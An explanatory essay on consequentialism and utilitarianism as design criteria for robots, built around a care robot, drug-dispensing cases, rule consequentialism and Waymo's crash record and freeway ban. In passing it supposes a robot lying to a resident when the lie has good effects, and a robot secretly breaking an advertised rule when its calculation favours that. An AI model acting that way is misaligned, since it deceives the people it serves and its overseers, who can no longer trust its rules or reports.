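# Consequentialism and utilitarianism as design criteria for robots: judging machine actions by their outcomes

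## What it means to judge a robot by its results

Consequentialism is the view that whether an action is right depends only on its consequences. Philosophers developed it for people and governments, but nothing in the definition requires the agent to be human. Since about 2004, researchers in a small field have tried applying it to machines. On this view, a robot acts rightly when no other action available to it would have led to a better outcome. Its makers' intentions, the rules in its software and the orders it received matter only to the extent that they affect the outcome.

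The example used throughout is a care robot that looks after two residents of a shared home, Anna and Ben, who spend their afternoons in the same sitting room. The robot can play music or leave the room quiet. Anna enjoys music, but Ben would usually rather have silence. Nobody's life depends on the decision, but it involves most of the difficulties that arise with ambulances and driverless cars.

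### The right and the good

Philosophers would separate two questions about the sitting room. What the robot ought to do is a question about the right, and what would make one afternoon better than another is a question about the good. A theory of the good answers the second question with an account of what makes an outcome better or worse.

Under consequentialism, whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are, but what counts as good is left almost entirely open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates this with a deliberately silly theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is absurd because of what it counts as good, but it is still consequentialist because it judges acts only by their consequences. So an engineer who calls a care robot "consequentialist" reveals very little about how it will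 treat the person in its care unless they also say which outcomes it counts as good.

Hedonism is one theory of what makes an outcome good. It holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, so music, money and health matter only because they bring pleasure or prevent pain. Utilitarianism is consequentialism that ranks outcomes by the total well-being of everyone affected, counting each person equally. The classical version equates well-being with pleasure minus pain. On the classical version, the robot should do whatever gives Anna and Ben the greatest combined pleasure minus pain.

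The main rival to consequentialism is deontology, the view that duties or rights require some acts and forbid others, even when violating them would give a better outcome. Suppose the robot promised Ben at lunch that the room would stay quiet until four. A deontologist thinks the promise is itself a reason to keep the music off. A classical utilitarian considers only the promise's effects, such as Ben's annoyance if the robot breaks it and whether he believes the robot tomorrow. Deontologists and utilitarians will often recommend the same action, but they disagree when breaking the promise would do slightly more good than keeping it.

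Jeremy Bentham set out utilitarianism in 1789, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it over the following century. *The History of Utilitarianism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces its main motive to a wish to get rid of useless and corrupt laws, and finds forerunners as early as Mozi in ancient China. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, was already asking how free-ranging mobile robots ought to behave, but machine ethics as a research programme dates from about 2004, when Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented a workshop paper under that name. Michael Anderson recalls, in Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), *Towards Moral Machines*, that the prevailing opinion then was that the idea was science fiction. One of the group's first programs, JEREMY, chose actions by Bentham's utilitarian calculation. In 2005 the AAAI, an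 American society for AI research, held a symposium on machine ethics, with papers on utilitarian robots and on deontological ones. The field is still small but active, and FEAR, a workshop on formal ethical agents and robots, scheduled its third meeting for Manchester in November 2026.

### How a robot picks an action

The textbook robot repeatedly senses its surroundings, builds a model of the situation, plans by comparing its possible next actions, and acts. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, describes sense-plan-act as the control system of most robots. In the sitting room, software turns raw signals from the microphone and camera into a description of the situation, which is that Anna is in the armchair, Ben is awake by the window, and it is ten past three. The planner lists some options, perhaps playing a record, playing it softly, asking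 first or doing nothing. It scores each option, and the robot carries out the one with the best score, using its loudspeaker or wheels as needed.

Ordinarily the score covers practical matters such as time, battery charge and the chance of bumping into a chair. Computer scientists call the function that produces it a utility function. It assigns a number to each state the robot might end up in, which lets the planner weigh conflicting goals against each other. The designer can bring ethics in here by adding a term for the residents' well-being to the sum, or by using an ethical score as a veto that removes some options before the comparison starts. Winfield's experimental robots worked by changing the selection step. A simulator inside the robot, called a consequence engine, predicted the result of each possible next action, and the robot's choice shifted accordingly.

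Many recent robots do not have such a clear loop. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, survey 89 works, most of them on networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, often as a short sequence of future movements. The simplest of these networks have no list of options and no line of code where anyone could attach a score. *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (2026), which presents a navigation system called PiJEPA, similarly criticizes models of this kind for choosing greedily, without explicit reasoning about future states.

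An ethical score can still influence a robot's behavior in other ways, most naturally through training. Kadam and Parsa describe a method called RECAP, which trains one network to estimate how well things are going and then trains the robot's controller on how much better than expected each action turned out. Its developers used it for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, and on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled the robots' throughput. They trained the robots to succeed at the job, but in principle they could replace that goal with a measure of the residents' well-being.

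Another option is to restore the planner. PiJEPA keeps the fast network but uses its proposals as a starting point for a separate planning stage, which predicts how the world will change using a learned model. Those predicted futures could then be ranked by score. Other systems use one model to write out a subtask in words ("switch on the radio") and another to carry it out, so a check could be added between the two.

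These routes differ in what an observer can later find out. An observer can inspect a score in the planner each time the robot acts. But a score used only in training shapes the robot's behavior and is not used again, so the finished robot may contain no score for Ben's afternoon.

### Scoring an option when the outcome is uncertain

A robot can rarely predict exactly what an action will lead to, so its planner typically scores each action by its expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is, but the term means little unless we specify what the number measures. For Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, it measured pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists today typically use it to represent preference, so a higher utility means only that the person prefers that outcome. In a warehouse robot,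 it may measure parcels per hour.

To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, with *a* for the action and *o* for an outcome:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome *o* if the robot does *a*, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

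Suppose the care robot has two options, with utilities that measure the residents' combined well-being. Option A is quiet piano music, which always does a little good (+1). Option B is a dance record from the residents' youth, which has a 90% chance of delighting them both (+3) and a 10% chance of reminding Ben of his late wife and ruining the day (−10).

$$EU(A) = 1 \times 1 = 1$$

$$EU(B) = 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 2.7 - 1 = 1.7$$

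B has the higher expected utility, so a robot that maximises expected utility plays the dance record.

The value 1.7 is roughly the average over a great many afternoons, provided the numbers are right. Any single afternoon brings either +3 or −10. The numbers have to be fairly accurate, because A is the better choice if the chance of the bad outcome is above 2 in 13, or about 15 per cent. An error of less than six percentage points in that one probability is enough to reverse the choice.

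The size of the utilities matters as much as their order. If the bad afternoon is given a utility of −20 instead of −10, the three outcomes rank exactly as before, but B's expected utility falls to 0.7 and the robot should play the piano music. The robot therefore cannot calculate expected utility from only the order in which Anna and Ben would prefer the outcomes (an ordinal scale). It also needs to have data on how much more they would like one outcome than another (a cardinal scale), which is hard to measure for happiness.

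Some people will still prefer A. A sure small good seems a sensible choice in a care home when the alternative carries a one-in-ten chance of a miserable day. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals (2022) lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to it. A defender of the theory can reply that if the bad day really is so bad, it should have been scored lower than −10. This reply works in many cases, but not for someone who accepts all the numbers and still dislikes the gamble.

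### Machines made safe and machines that hold principles

A robot can behave well without containing anything like an ethical score. The philosopher James Moor drew the distinction most of the field still uses, between implicit and explicit ethical agents. In Moor (2009), *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, an implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers built ethical considerations, usually safety or security, into the way it works, such as a cash machine that gives out the right amount of money or a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are near the ground. An explicit ethical agent has general principles of conduct and applies them to its situation. Moor describes the first as acting according to ethics and the second as acting *from* ethics.

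He places these two between a lower and a higher grade. The lower grade includes anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. The higher grade consists of full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will. Normal adult humans are the prime example.

A care robot with a factory limit on its volume is an implicit ethical agent. If it represents Anna's and Ben's well-being in some way and weighs the two before each song, it is arguably an explicit one. The line between the two is not always clear. Winfield argued in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that his own robot was explicit because it simulated the consequences of its next actions and chose between them using a rule about harm. In the same piece he called it an "ethical zombie" because it had no choice about the rule and could not justify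 what it did. Calling it explicit seems generous under Moor's definition, which requires sensitive judgements across a variety of situations and reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Winfield's robot had a single hard-coded concern and operated in a very narrow world. In 2025 he wrote that there were no real-world ethical robots.

The distinction matters for consequentialism because the theory does not favour the explicit kind. If the volume limit gives Anna and Ben better afternoons than the weighing does, a consequentialist should prefer the volume limit.

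### Three ways to use the criterion

Utilitarians draw a distinction for people, too, between a standard of rightness and a decision method. A standard of rightness determines whether an action was right, whether or not anyone applied it at the time. A decision method is the procedure a person or robot uses to choose an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the standard to the laws of physics, which govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers need not calculate forces before a shot. Bentham did not expect anyone to run through his calculation before every moral judgement. For robots, "judge it by its results" could therefore describe three quite different jobs.

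The robot can do the calculation itself. Before each record, it estimates how the music will affect Anna and Ben, adds up the effects, and picks the option with the highest expected total. The outcome standard is then also the decision method, so the robot needs all of these estimates when it acts.

Alternatively, the designers can do the calculating themselves and give the robot a simple rule. They might test several rules in a few dozen homes, such as playing music only between two and four, or asking both residents every time, and install whichever rule leaves people best off. The robot needs no concept of happiness to follow it. There is a good case for this approach. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, reports on a 2016 seminar whose participants asked whether rule-based approaches might outperform direct optimisation when information and computing power are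 limited. It also describes some versions of rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and the rules by their results, as attempts to reconcile consequentialism with those limits.

Finally, people outside the project can apply the criterion to the robot's record. Ben's daughter, or an inspector, looks back over six months and asks whether the two residents did better than they would have done with a different robot or with none. She or the inspector needs evidence of what happened but not access to the robot's reasoning, and can apply the criterion even if the robot's programmers were deontologists. Fisher and colleagues report that participants at the seminar agreed that some machines, including driverless cars, should carry "ethical black boxes" that record their moral decision-making for accident investigators. Such a box would help explain a bad afternoon, but a consequentialist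 inspector would also want a separate record of how Anna and Ben were. Moor, who also wanted to test robots empirically, suggested comparing their decisions with human ones or asking them for justifications, and thought the justifications more credible because humans disagree so much about ethics. A fluent justification, however, would give a consequentialist inspector at best indirect evidence of how the residents did.

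The three uses can lead to different judgments of the same machine. A robot that calculates from bad estimates may have a much worse record than one that runs on a simple timer. An objection to one use also may not apply equally to the others. No robot can work out everyone's happiness in half a second, which is a serious problem for the robot that calculates, a minor one for designers with months to run trials, and no problem for the inspector. But nobody knows how to measure happiness, and that is a problem for all of them.

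## Consequentialism: why only the outcome decides

Ben's daughter can judge the robot's six months without looking inside it because the definition of consequentialism contains so little. Let $A$ be the set of acts open to the robot at some moment, $o_a$ the outcome that would follow if it did act $a$, and $V(o)$ the value of an outcome. Then

$$a \text{ is right} \iff V(o_a) \ge V(o_b)\ \text{ for every } b \in A$$

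Philosophers call this act consequentialism, because it tests each act separately. Only an act's outcome counts in the formula, so if two acts open to the robot would lead to equally good outcomes, they are both right or both wrong, however much they differ in other ways.

An outcome here means everything that would happen if the robot did the act, including effects on strangers and effects years later. Whether an act is right also depends on which acts are in $A$. If the robot has no means of asking Anna what she wants, its failure to ask cannot make its choice wrong, although its designers may have acted wrongly in leaving that option out. Some consequentialists think requiring the best outcome is too strict. They hold satisficing consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its outcome is good enough.

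### What the definition leaves out

Under consequentialism, a maker's intentions do not affect whether a robot's action is right. Suppose two care robots in different homes play the same waltz. One maker wanted to cheer residents up and the other wanted to sell them a music subscription. If the afternoon goes equally well in both homes, and nothing better was available in either, both robots acted rightly. The maker's motive is still useful evidence about future outcomes, since a robot built to sell subscriptions will probably play the waltz to people who want silence.

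The type of act makes no difference in itself either. The robot could spare everyone an argument by telling Ben that the record player is broken. Many deontologists would object that this is a lie. A consequentialist would judge the lie by its effects, such as whether Ben would find out and whether he would then believe the robot about his tablets. A consequentialist would also judge past promises, like the one the robot made to Ben at lunch, by the effects of keeping or breaking them.

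For engineers, the most important distinction that consequentialism omits is probably the one between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think doing harm is worse. The robot harms Anna if it rolls into her and she falls. It allows her to come to harm if it detects her walking towards a wet patch of floor and stays silent, and she slips. In the formula, staying silent is a member of $A$ like any other action, and Anna's broken hip has the same value either way. In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) accepted this for the household robot he proposed, which was not to miss a chance to preserve life through inaction. A robot whose only duty is to do no harm can usually satisfy it by switching itself off, but a consequentialist robot can't rely on this, because switching off is scored by its outcome like every other action.

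An engineer who dislikes these omissions can undo some of them through the theory of the good, for instance by subtracting five points from an outcome for each lie it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes consequentialists who do something similar by counting false belief as bad in itself. This does not fully satisfy deontologists, because a robot that subtracts five points for every lie, whoever tells it, will tell one lie itself to stop Anna and Ben from telling each other two.

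To prevent that, the engineer can subtract points only for the robot's own lies. Philosophers call such a value agent-relative, because the ranking of outcomes depends on who is acting. Some say this is no longer consequentialism, which requires a ranking that everyone can share. Others allow it, and a few have argued that one can rewrite any plausible moral theory as a consequentialist one by adjusting what counts as good. If they are correct, the label means little, and we learn more about a robot from its scoring function than from its designers' school of ethics.

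### Does the theory suit machines?

One argument for judging robots by outcomes starts from what robots may lack:

1. We can judge an act by the agent's intentions only if the agent has intentions.
2. A robot may have no intentions.
3. A robot's acts do have effects on people.
4. We can judge an act by its effects whatever is or is not going on inside the agent.

So, the argument concludes, we should judge a robot's acts by their effects alone.

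A deontologist can forbid a robot to lock Anna in her room without believing that the robot intends anything. It is hard to deny that judging by intentions requires an agent who has them, but intention is only one of the things a deontologist judges. An observer can detect a false statement, a locked bedroom door or a broken promise without any view about the robot's mind.

Whether robots lack intentions depends on what an intention is. If having one requires consciousness, today's robots very likely have none. But a robot with a planner stores a goal, predicts what each action would lead to, and acts on the prediction. An engineer can read the plan and see whether Ben's distress was a step towards the goal or a side effect, a distinction that often matters to deontologists who care about intention. The claim that robots lack intentions is more convincing for networks that turn camera images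 directly into movements, because they may contain no plan to read.

A robot's acts have effects, but so does a falling tree, and nobody thinks the tree acted wrongly. One difference is that the tree had no alternatives, whereas the formula compares an act with the other acts available. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because the comparison requires some knowledge of the agent after all. A planner holds an explicit list of options, so we know what $A$ contains. If the robot uses a network that has no such list, somebody has to decide what the robot could have done before applying the formula, and different people will draw up different lists.

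The conclusion that outcomes alone decide is therefore too strong, because the absence of intentions gives us no reason to ignore the type of act or the promise. The argument does support the weaker claim that people who disagree completely about machine minds can still apply an outcome test together.

Another standard objection to consequentialism, that it demands too much of people, does not apply to robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to spend $100 to replace a serviceable but dirty pair of shoes. The money could save a life if given to charity, so the theory implies that buying the shoes is wrong. The objection has force because people have their own lives to lead. A care robot, as far as anyone knows, has no personal desires or free time to sacrifice. Its owner has both, however, and may object if the robot gives away household money.

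### Three drugs and a robot that cannot tell them apart

The formula uses the outcome that would actually follow, and a robot rarely has that information when it acts. The best-known test of this problem is the philosopher Frank Jackson's 1991 example of a doctor treating a patient's skin complaint. In the version used here, a medicine-dispensing robot replaces the doctor and treats Anna, who has a painful but harmless rash.

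The robot has three drugs. Drug A will certainly relieve the rash without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure Anna and the other will kill her, but the robot cannot tell which is which. Let relief have a utility of 6, a cure 10 and death −1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and others with a similar pattern would also work.

$$EU(A) = 6$$

$$EU(B) = EU(C) = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-1000) = -495$$

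On one version of consequentialism, the actual outcome determines whether an act is right. The right act is then to give whichever drug is the cure, but the robot cannot know in advance which one that is. It can work out only that giving A is wrong, since one of the other two drugs would do better. Yet any sensible doctor would give A. On the rival version, the expected outcome determines whether an act is right, and A is right by a wide margin.

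Suppose a laboratory finds the next day that B was the cure. The verdicts are then as follows.

| The robot gave | What happened to Anna | Judged by actual outcome | Judged by expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Some relief | Wrong, because B would have cured her | Right |
| B | Cured | Right | Wrong, because it risked her life for a small gain |
| C | Died | Wrong | Wrong |

The laboratory's finding does not change the last column, because the robot did not have that finding when it acted. The two versions differ over both A and B, and B is the more worrying case for an inspector. A robot that gives B and cures Anna has acted on the same information as a robot that gives C and kills her. An inspector who goes by the actual outcome of this one case will pass the first robot, which will kill about half its patients if it keeps choosing in the same way.

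Still, there is a case for judging by the actual outcome. Anna's doctor might well say, on reading the laboratory's report, "We should have given her B." She would regret the missed cure, and no calculation of the odds would lessen her regret. Defenders of this version separate wrongness from blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Alice, who buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians say that Alice acted wrongly but blamelessly, since she could not have foreseen the crash. With a dispensing robot, it is less obvious whom to blame. Presumably the designers are at fault if they could have installed a cheap test to tell B from C and did not.

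### Whose expectations count?

Anyone who judges by expected outcomes has to say whose expectations count. Suppose the bottle of C has a warning printed on the back, which the robot's camera could have read if the robot had turned the bottle round. Giving A was right by the robot's own estimates, but giving B was right by the estimates it would have made after reading the warning. In the encyclopedia's human equivalent, Bob fails to notice that the hamburger he feeds his children is rotten. He did nothing wrong if only the consequences he foresaw matter, but he acted wrongly if the consequences he could have foreseen matter.

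If a robot acts wrongly only when it foresees harm, a manufacturer can make a robot that never acts wrongly by giving it a predictor that never foresees harm. Foreseeable outcomes are a better test, because we then judge the robot's choice by what a competently built robot would have predicted in the same situation. Consequentialism does not define competence, so engineers, regulators and courts would have to.

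Another way to make the problem smaller is to count fewer consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone gives a friend a set of steak knives. The pattern on the handles reminds the friend of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs him to death. Traditional consequentialists count the death among the results of the gift, while the law would usually treat her decision as the cause. A robot would have much less to predict under a theory that counted only results without such an intervening choice, but according to the encyclopedia nobody has developed one. Such a theory would also excuse a robot that handed a knife to an enraged resident, unless it made an exception for results that anyone could foresee.

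Sometimes there seem to be no probabilities worth using. De Luca-Baratta argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Social Robots, and the Mitigation of Risk* that the design of driverless cars is such a case. Suppose designers must decide whether a car should sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. But if buyers avoid such cars and keep driving themselves, more people may die overall, and a car that always protects its passenger could be the better choice. De Luca-Baratta holds that nobody can predict which design would lead to fewer deaths, and that ordinary consequentialism therefore gives the designers no guidance. He proposes that in such cases they should minimise the risk of the outcomes they know to be gravely harmful.

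This works for his simplest example, a man deciding whether to throw a brick off a roof on a foggy night. Keeping the brick reduces the risk to zero. This approach helps much less with the cars, where either design might lead to thousands of deaths, because choosing the less risky one requires the same missing estimate. He may also overstate how little is known, since makers can survey buyers or sell the two designs in different cities and compare the results.

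### A test for acts and a way of choosing them

Critics of utilitarian machines have based a general objection on this ignorance. If the right act is the one with the best actual results, a robot would have to be omniscient to act rightly, and no robot is. Cloos found the objection in the 2004 machine ethics paper by Anderson, Anderson and Armen. He paired it with a 2000 complaint by Allen, Varner and Zinser that no machine could calculate all the consequences of every act for everyone for all time.

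Cloos replies that both objections come from mistaking the utilitarian standard of rightness for a decision method. The robot can use a different procedure to choose its actions. He picked expected utility, with probabilities that the robot updates as it observes more of the household.

According to this reply, the robot in the three-drug case chooses by expected utility and gives A. Someone who judges by actual outcomes can later say without contradiction that the act was wrong, because B would have cured Anna, and that the robot used the best method available to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing. An investment is good because of its return, but trying to pick the share with the highest return may be a poor way to invest, and many people do better with an index fund.

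Cloos's reply answers the charge that utilitarianism requires the impossible, but it is weaker against the complaint about calculation. A robot that uses expected utility still needs a list of each act's possible outcomes and their probabilities, and in an ordinary house there is no clear point at which to stop listing outcomes. To limit the possible outcomes, Cloos planned to start the Utilibot in a laboratory flat with one resident and a few chores.

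The reply also does not show that expected utility is the best method. Consequentialists judge methods by their results too, and a short list of instructions may produce better results.

Engineers can judge a machine by its outcomes even if the machine doesn't use that standard to choose its actions. For example, they judge a lift by how many passengers it injures, although the lift has no concept of injury. They need the standard to choose between two brake designs. Some philosophers find it odd that a moral theory could imply that agents should ignore it, but this is mostly not odd when the agents are machines.

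### Fixed rules chosen for their results

If a short list of instructions can do better than calculation, a maker might give the robot rules instead. A consequentialist could have two quite different reasons for doing so.

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose general acceptance would have better consequences than the acceptance of any alternative. They refer to acceptance because the more familiar test, "What if everybody did that?", gives silly answers. If nobody had children, the species would die out, but it is not wrong for a couple to have none. General acceptance of a rule that permits childlessness does no harm, because enough people want children anyway.

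For people, "general acceptance" is a thought experiment. For robots it can be a software update. A manufacturer that installs a rule in ten thousand dispensers finds out what happens when ten thousand dispensers follow it. Philosophers who design rules for people also have to allow for the cost of teaching them and for those who forget or cheat. A written program has neither problem, so the best rules for robots may be longer and stricter than the best rules for nurses. (A network trained to follow a written rule is less dependable, and some of the old allowances return.)

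R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, kept consequences as the standard for judging each action but used rules as a method for making decisions. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he distinguished two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple learned principles, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they decide which principles to adopt, and what to do when principles conflict, by asking what would have the best consequences. Hare imagined an "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias, who could do all his thinking at the critical level. People cannot do this because they lack time and information, and they easily persuade themselves that the greater good requires what suits them.

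A care robot may not favour itself in this way, but like people, it is short of time and information. So a natural way to apply Hare's scheme is to divide the levels between the robot and its makers. The robot follows rules while it works, and the designers do the critical thinking, with trial results and weeks to discuss them. When two rules conflict, the robot calls a nurse. Trials matter more for a robot's rules than for people's moral intuitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in connection with Hare, that one can defend ordinary moral intuitions on the grounds that they evolved to produce good results, but a robot's rules have no such history.

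Suppose the dispenser has a rule never to hand over a drug without scanning its barcode. One night the barcode on Anna's painkillers is smudged, so the robot refuses to dispense them, even though they are the right pills, and she lies awake in pain. A rule consequentialist and Hare would build the same robot, but they could judge its refusal differently. A rule consequentialist says the robot acted rightly, provided the rule is the best one. Hare could say that the makers were right to install the rule but that the robot's act was not the best available.

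The standard objection to both is that if handing over the pills would do more good on this occasion, someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to want the robot to refuse. In 1956 J. J. C. Smart, a defender of act utilitarianism, called following a rule in such cases "rule worship". Mistakes by other robots in other homes do not seem to make it wrong for this robot to help Anna tonight.

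The usual answer is that the robot cannot tell whether tonight is one of the nights when its calculation is right. Suppose it calculates on a thousand occasions that skipping the scan would help. It is right on 950 of them, with a gain of 1 each time. On the other 50 it hands over the wrong drug, with a loss of 40 each time.

$$950 \times 1 - 50 \times 40 = 950 - 2000 = -1050$$

Breaking the rule is better on 95 per cent of these occasions, but a robot that breaks it whenever doing so seems better will still do much more harm than good. Residents may also stop taking their pills if they learn that the dispenser sometimes relies on guesses.

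This answer depends on the numbers. With a loss of 10 for each mistake, the total would be +450 and the robot should break the rule. If some sign separates the 950 good occasions from the 50 bad ones, such as a legible name on the label, the makers should write it into the rule as an exception and then look for another. Critics of rule consequentialism say that this process never stops, and that a rule with every useful exception would require just what act consequentialism requires. But for a real dispenser, it stops when the makers run out of signs that its camera can read reliably.

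The case for fixed rules is strongest where a robot predicts badly and its mistakes cause serious harm, and it gets weaker as prediction improves. Cloos expected such improvement when he rejected the approach of the Care-O-bot, a German household robot that relied on duplicate sensors and restrictions on its movements. He called this "hard coding" safety and did not think it would last as robots took on more tasks. A manufacturer might also be tempted to advertise a fixed rule but let the robot secretly break it when it calculates that doing so would produce a better outcome. Sidgwick considered something similar for an elite who were good at calculating consequences. In a care home, the deception would presumably fail once a relative asked for the robot's logs.

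### Waymo's record and a single wrong turn

Judging a rule by its outcomes on a thousand occasions can lead to a very different conclusion from judging what a robot did on one of them. The driverless taxis of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, are an example.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes involving an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82% (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the estimated reduction is 95%. As a consequentialist would want, the company counts every such crash in which one of its moving cars hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

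Waymo made this comparison itself and has an interest in the result. It used crash reports that federal regulators require, published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and put the data online for others to check. It also raised the injury figures for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, did a separate analysis of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Leaving out scrapes too minor for a person to report, its researchers found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where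 there was little data. The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Still, the benefit is very likely real, because two analyses with different methods came within a percentage point of each other on injuries.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state starting November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and it also paused its freeway service elsewhere.

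Waymo's cars had also driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times before a recall in June, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department said the incursions had continued despite corrective measures. Later in November, Waymo recalled its cars again because of problems with closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this recall covered all 4,488 of its cars.

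Waymo's reply and the department's order rest on the two versions of consequentialism from the drug case. Waymo judged the drive into the closure by its actual outcome, which was little harm. The department went by the expected outcome, which made the drive a bad act because people were working on foot where a car should never have been. It is hard to see how a safety regulator could judge it any other way.

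The 82% figure does not count against the department's decision, partly because it comes from other roads. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways because the company had too few miles there for a fair comparison, and the institute's data end in 2024, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

An average can also hide a rare situation almost completely. Suppose, for illustration, that one mile in 100,000 passes a closed work zone, and that Waymo's cars are a hundred times as dangerous there as an average human driver. A million miles would include ten such miles, with an injury rate of 377 per million miles.

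$$10 \times \frac{377}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.004$$

Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.674 and the headline figure would still be 82%, but the construction workers would have good reason to be unimpressed by those numbers.

Most importantly, the figure compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, whereas the definition at the start of this section compares an act with its alternatives. A car at the edge of a closure can drive in or stay out. If staying out is better, driving in is wrong, however well human drivers would have done and however many crashes the fleet has avoided elsewhere. The same goes for policies. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are better than human drivers on city streets, but it does not show that allowing the cars on freeways is better than keeping them off until the software works, which is what the department chose to do.

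The department could still be wrong by consequentialist standards. If passengers switch to human drivers for freeway trips, and Waymo's cars are safer on freeways overall despite the work zones, the ban will cause more injuries than it prevents. Nobody can yet tell from the published data. One could also object on the grounds of rights, rather than total injuries, that a worker in a closure should not have to accept a risk just because it comes with fewer injuries to other people.

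## Hedonism, and how it turns consequentialism into utilitarianism

Without a theory of the good, the formula for act consequentialism does not rule out any act. Suppose the robot could play loud music at three in the morning. If we give that outcome a value of 1 and every other outcome 0, playing the music becomes the only right act.

Gips made a similar point from an engineering perspective. He wrote that a consequentialist robot would need ways to describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict what each would lead to, and evaluate the result. He thought prediction was extremely difficult, but he placed the ethics in the evaluation. Two care robots with identical cameras, planners and simulators could still treat Anna and Ben quite differently if they evaluated results differently. For example, a robot that counts hours without a complaint will do well if it keeps both of them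 asleep, while one that counts pleasure has a reason to play them music.

### Pleasure as the only good

Consequentialism doesn't specify which outcomes are good. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Heathwood's *Hedonism* (2013) gives medicine as an example of something that is good only for what it brings about, and hedonists think the same of friendship, knowledge and freedom.

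Hedonism in philosophy is broader than the everyday sense of the word. Philosophical hedonists count the pleasure of reading a novel as well as the pleasure of eating chocolate, and they do not have to recommend chasing either, since many people enjoy their lives most when they are aiming at something other than pleasure. A hedonist designer might therefore build a robot that helps Anna finish her quilt rather than one that asks her every ten minutes whether she is happy.

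Bentham and Mill argued for hedonism from the psychological claim that, roughly, people desire only their own pleasure for its own sake. If only what a person desires for its own sake is good for them, then only their own pleasure is good for them. Heathwood reports that almost everyone now rejects this argument, including hedonists. One objection to the psychological claim is that a father can want his daughter to be happy after he dies, and he cannot want that as a means to his own enjoyment. The other premise is also a problem for hedonists because it bases what is good for a person on their desires, which is a rival theory.

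A better argument starts from cases where the enjoyment is missing. If the robot arranges for Ben to have visitors, a chess trophy and healthy blood pressure, but he is completely unmoved by all of it, it is hard to insist that his life has improved. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, bases the case for hedonism on the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects the being's experience.

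This principle is reasonable, but it isn't enough to establish hedonism. Even if a friendship must affect Ben's experience to do him any good, a real friendship could still do him more good than an imaginary one he enjoys just as much.

### Is pleasure a sensation or an attitude?

Anna likes the piano and Ben likes the silence afterwards. The robot can add up their pleasure only if the two experiences have something in common.

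The felt-quality theory holds that all pleasures share a feeling. Sidgwick looked for this feeling in his own experience and could not find one quality common to everything he enjoyed, from coarse pleasures to refined ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* sets out the defenders' reply that experiences as different as hearing a piano and hearing nothing may come with the same pleasantness.

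In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), the philosopher Fred Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude. The basic kind is being pleased that something is the case. A father can be pleased that his daughter has a new job without having any particular sensation. A sensory pleasure, such as the taste of salted peanuts, is a sensation that the person is pleased to be having. On this view, pleasures vary so much because people can be pleased about almost anything.

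Feldman wrote that attitudinal pleasures "need not have any feel." Mason (2007) finds this implausible and suggests that Feldman could keep most of his theory by allowing that the attitude itself feels like something.

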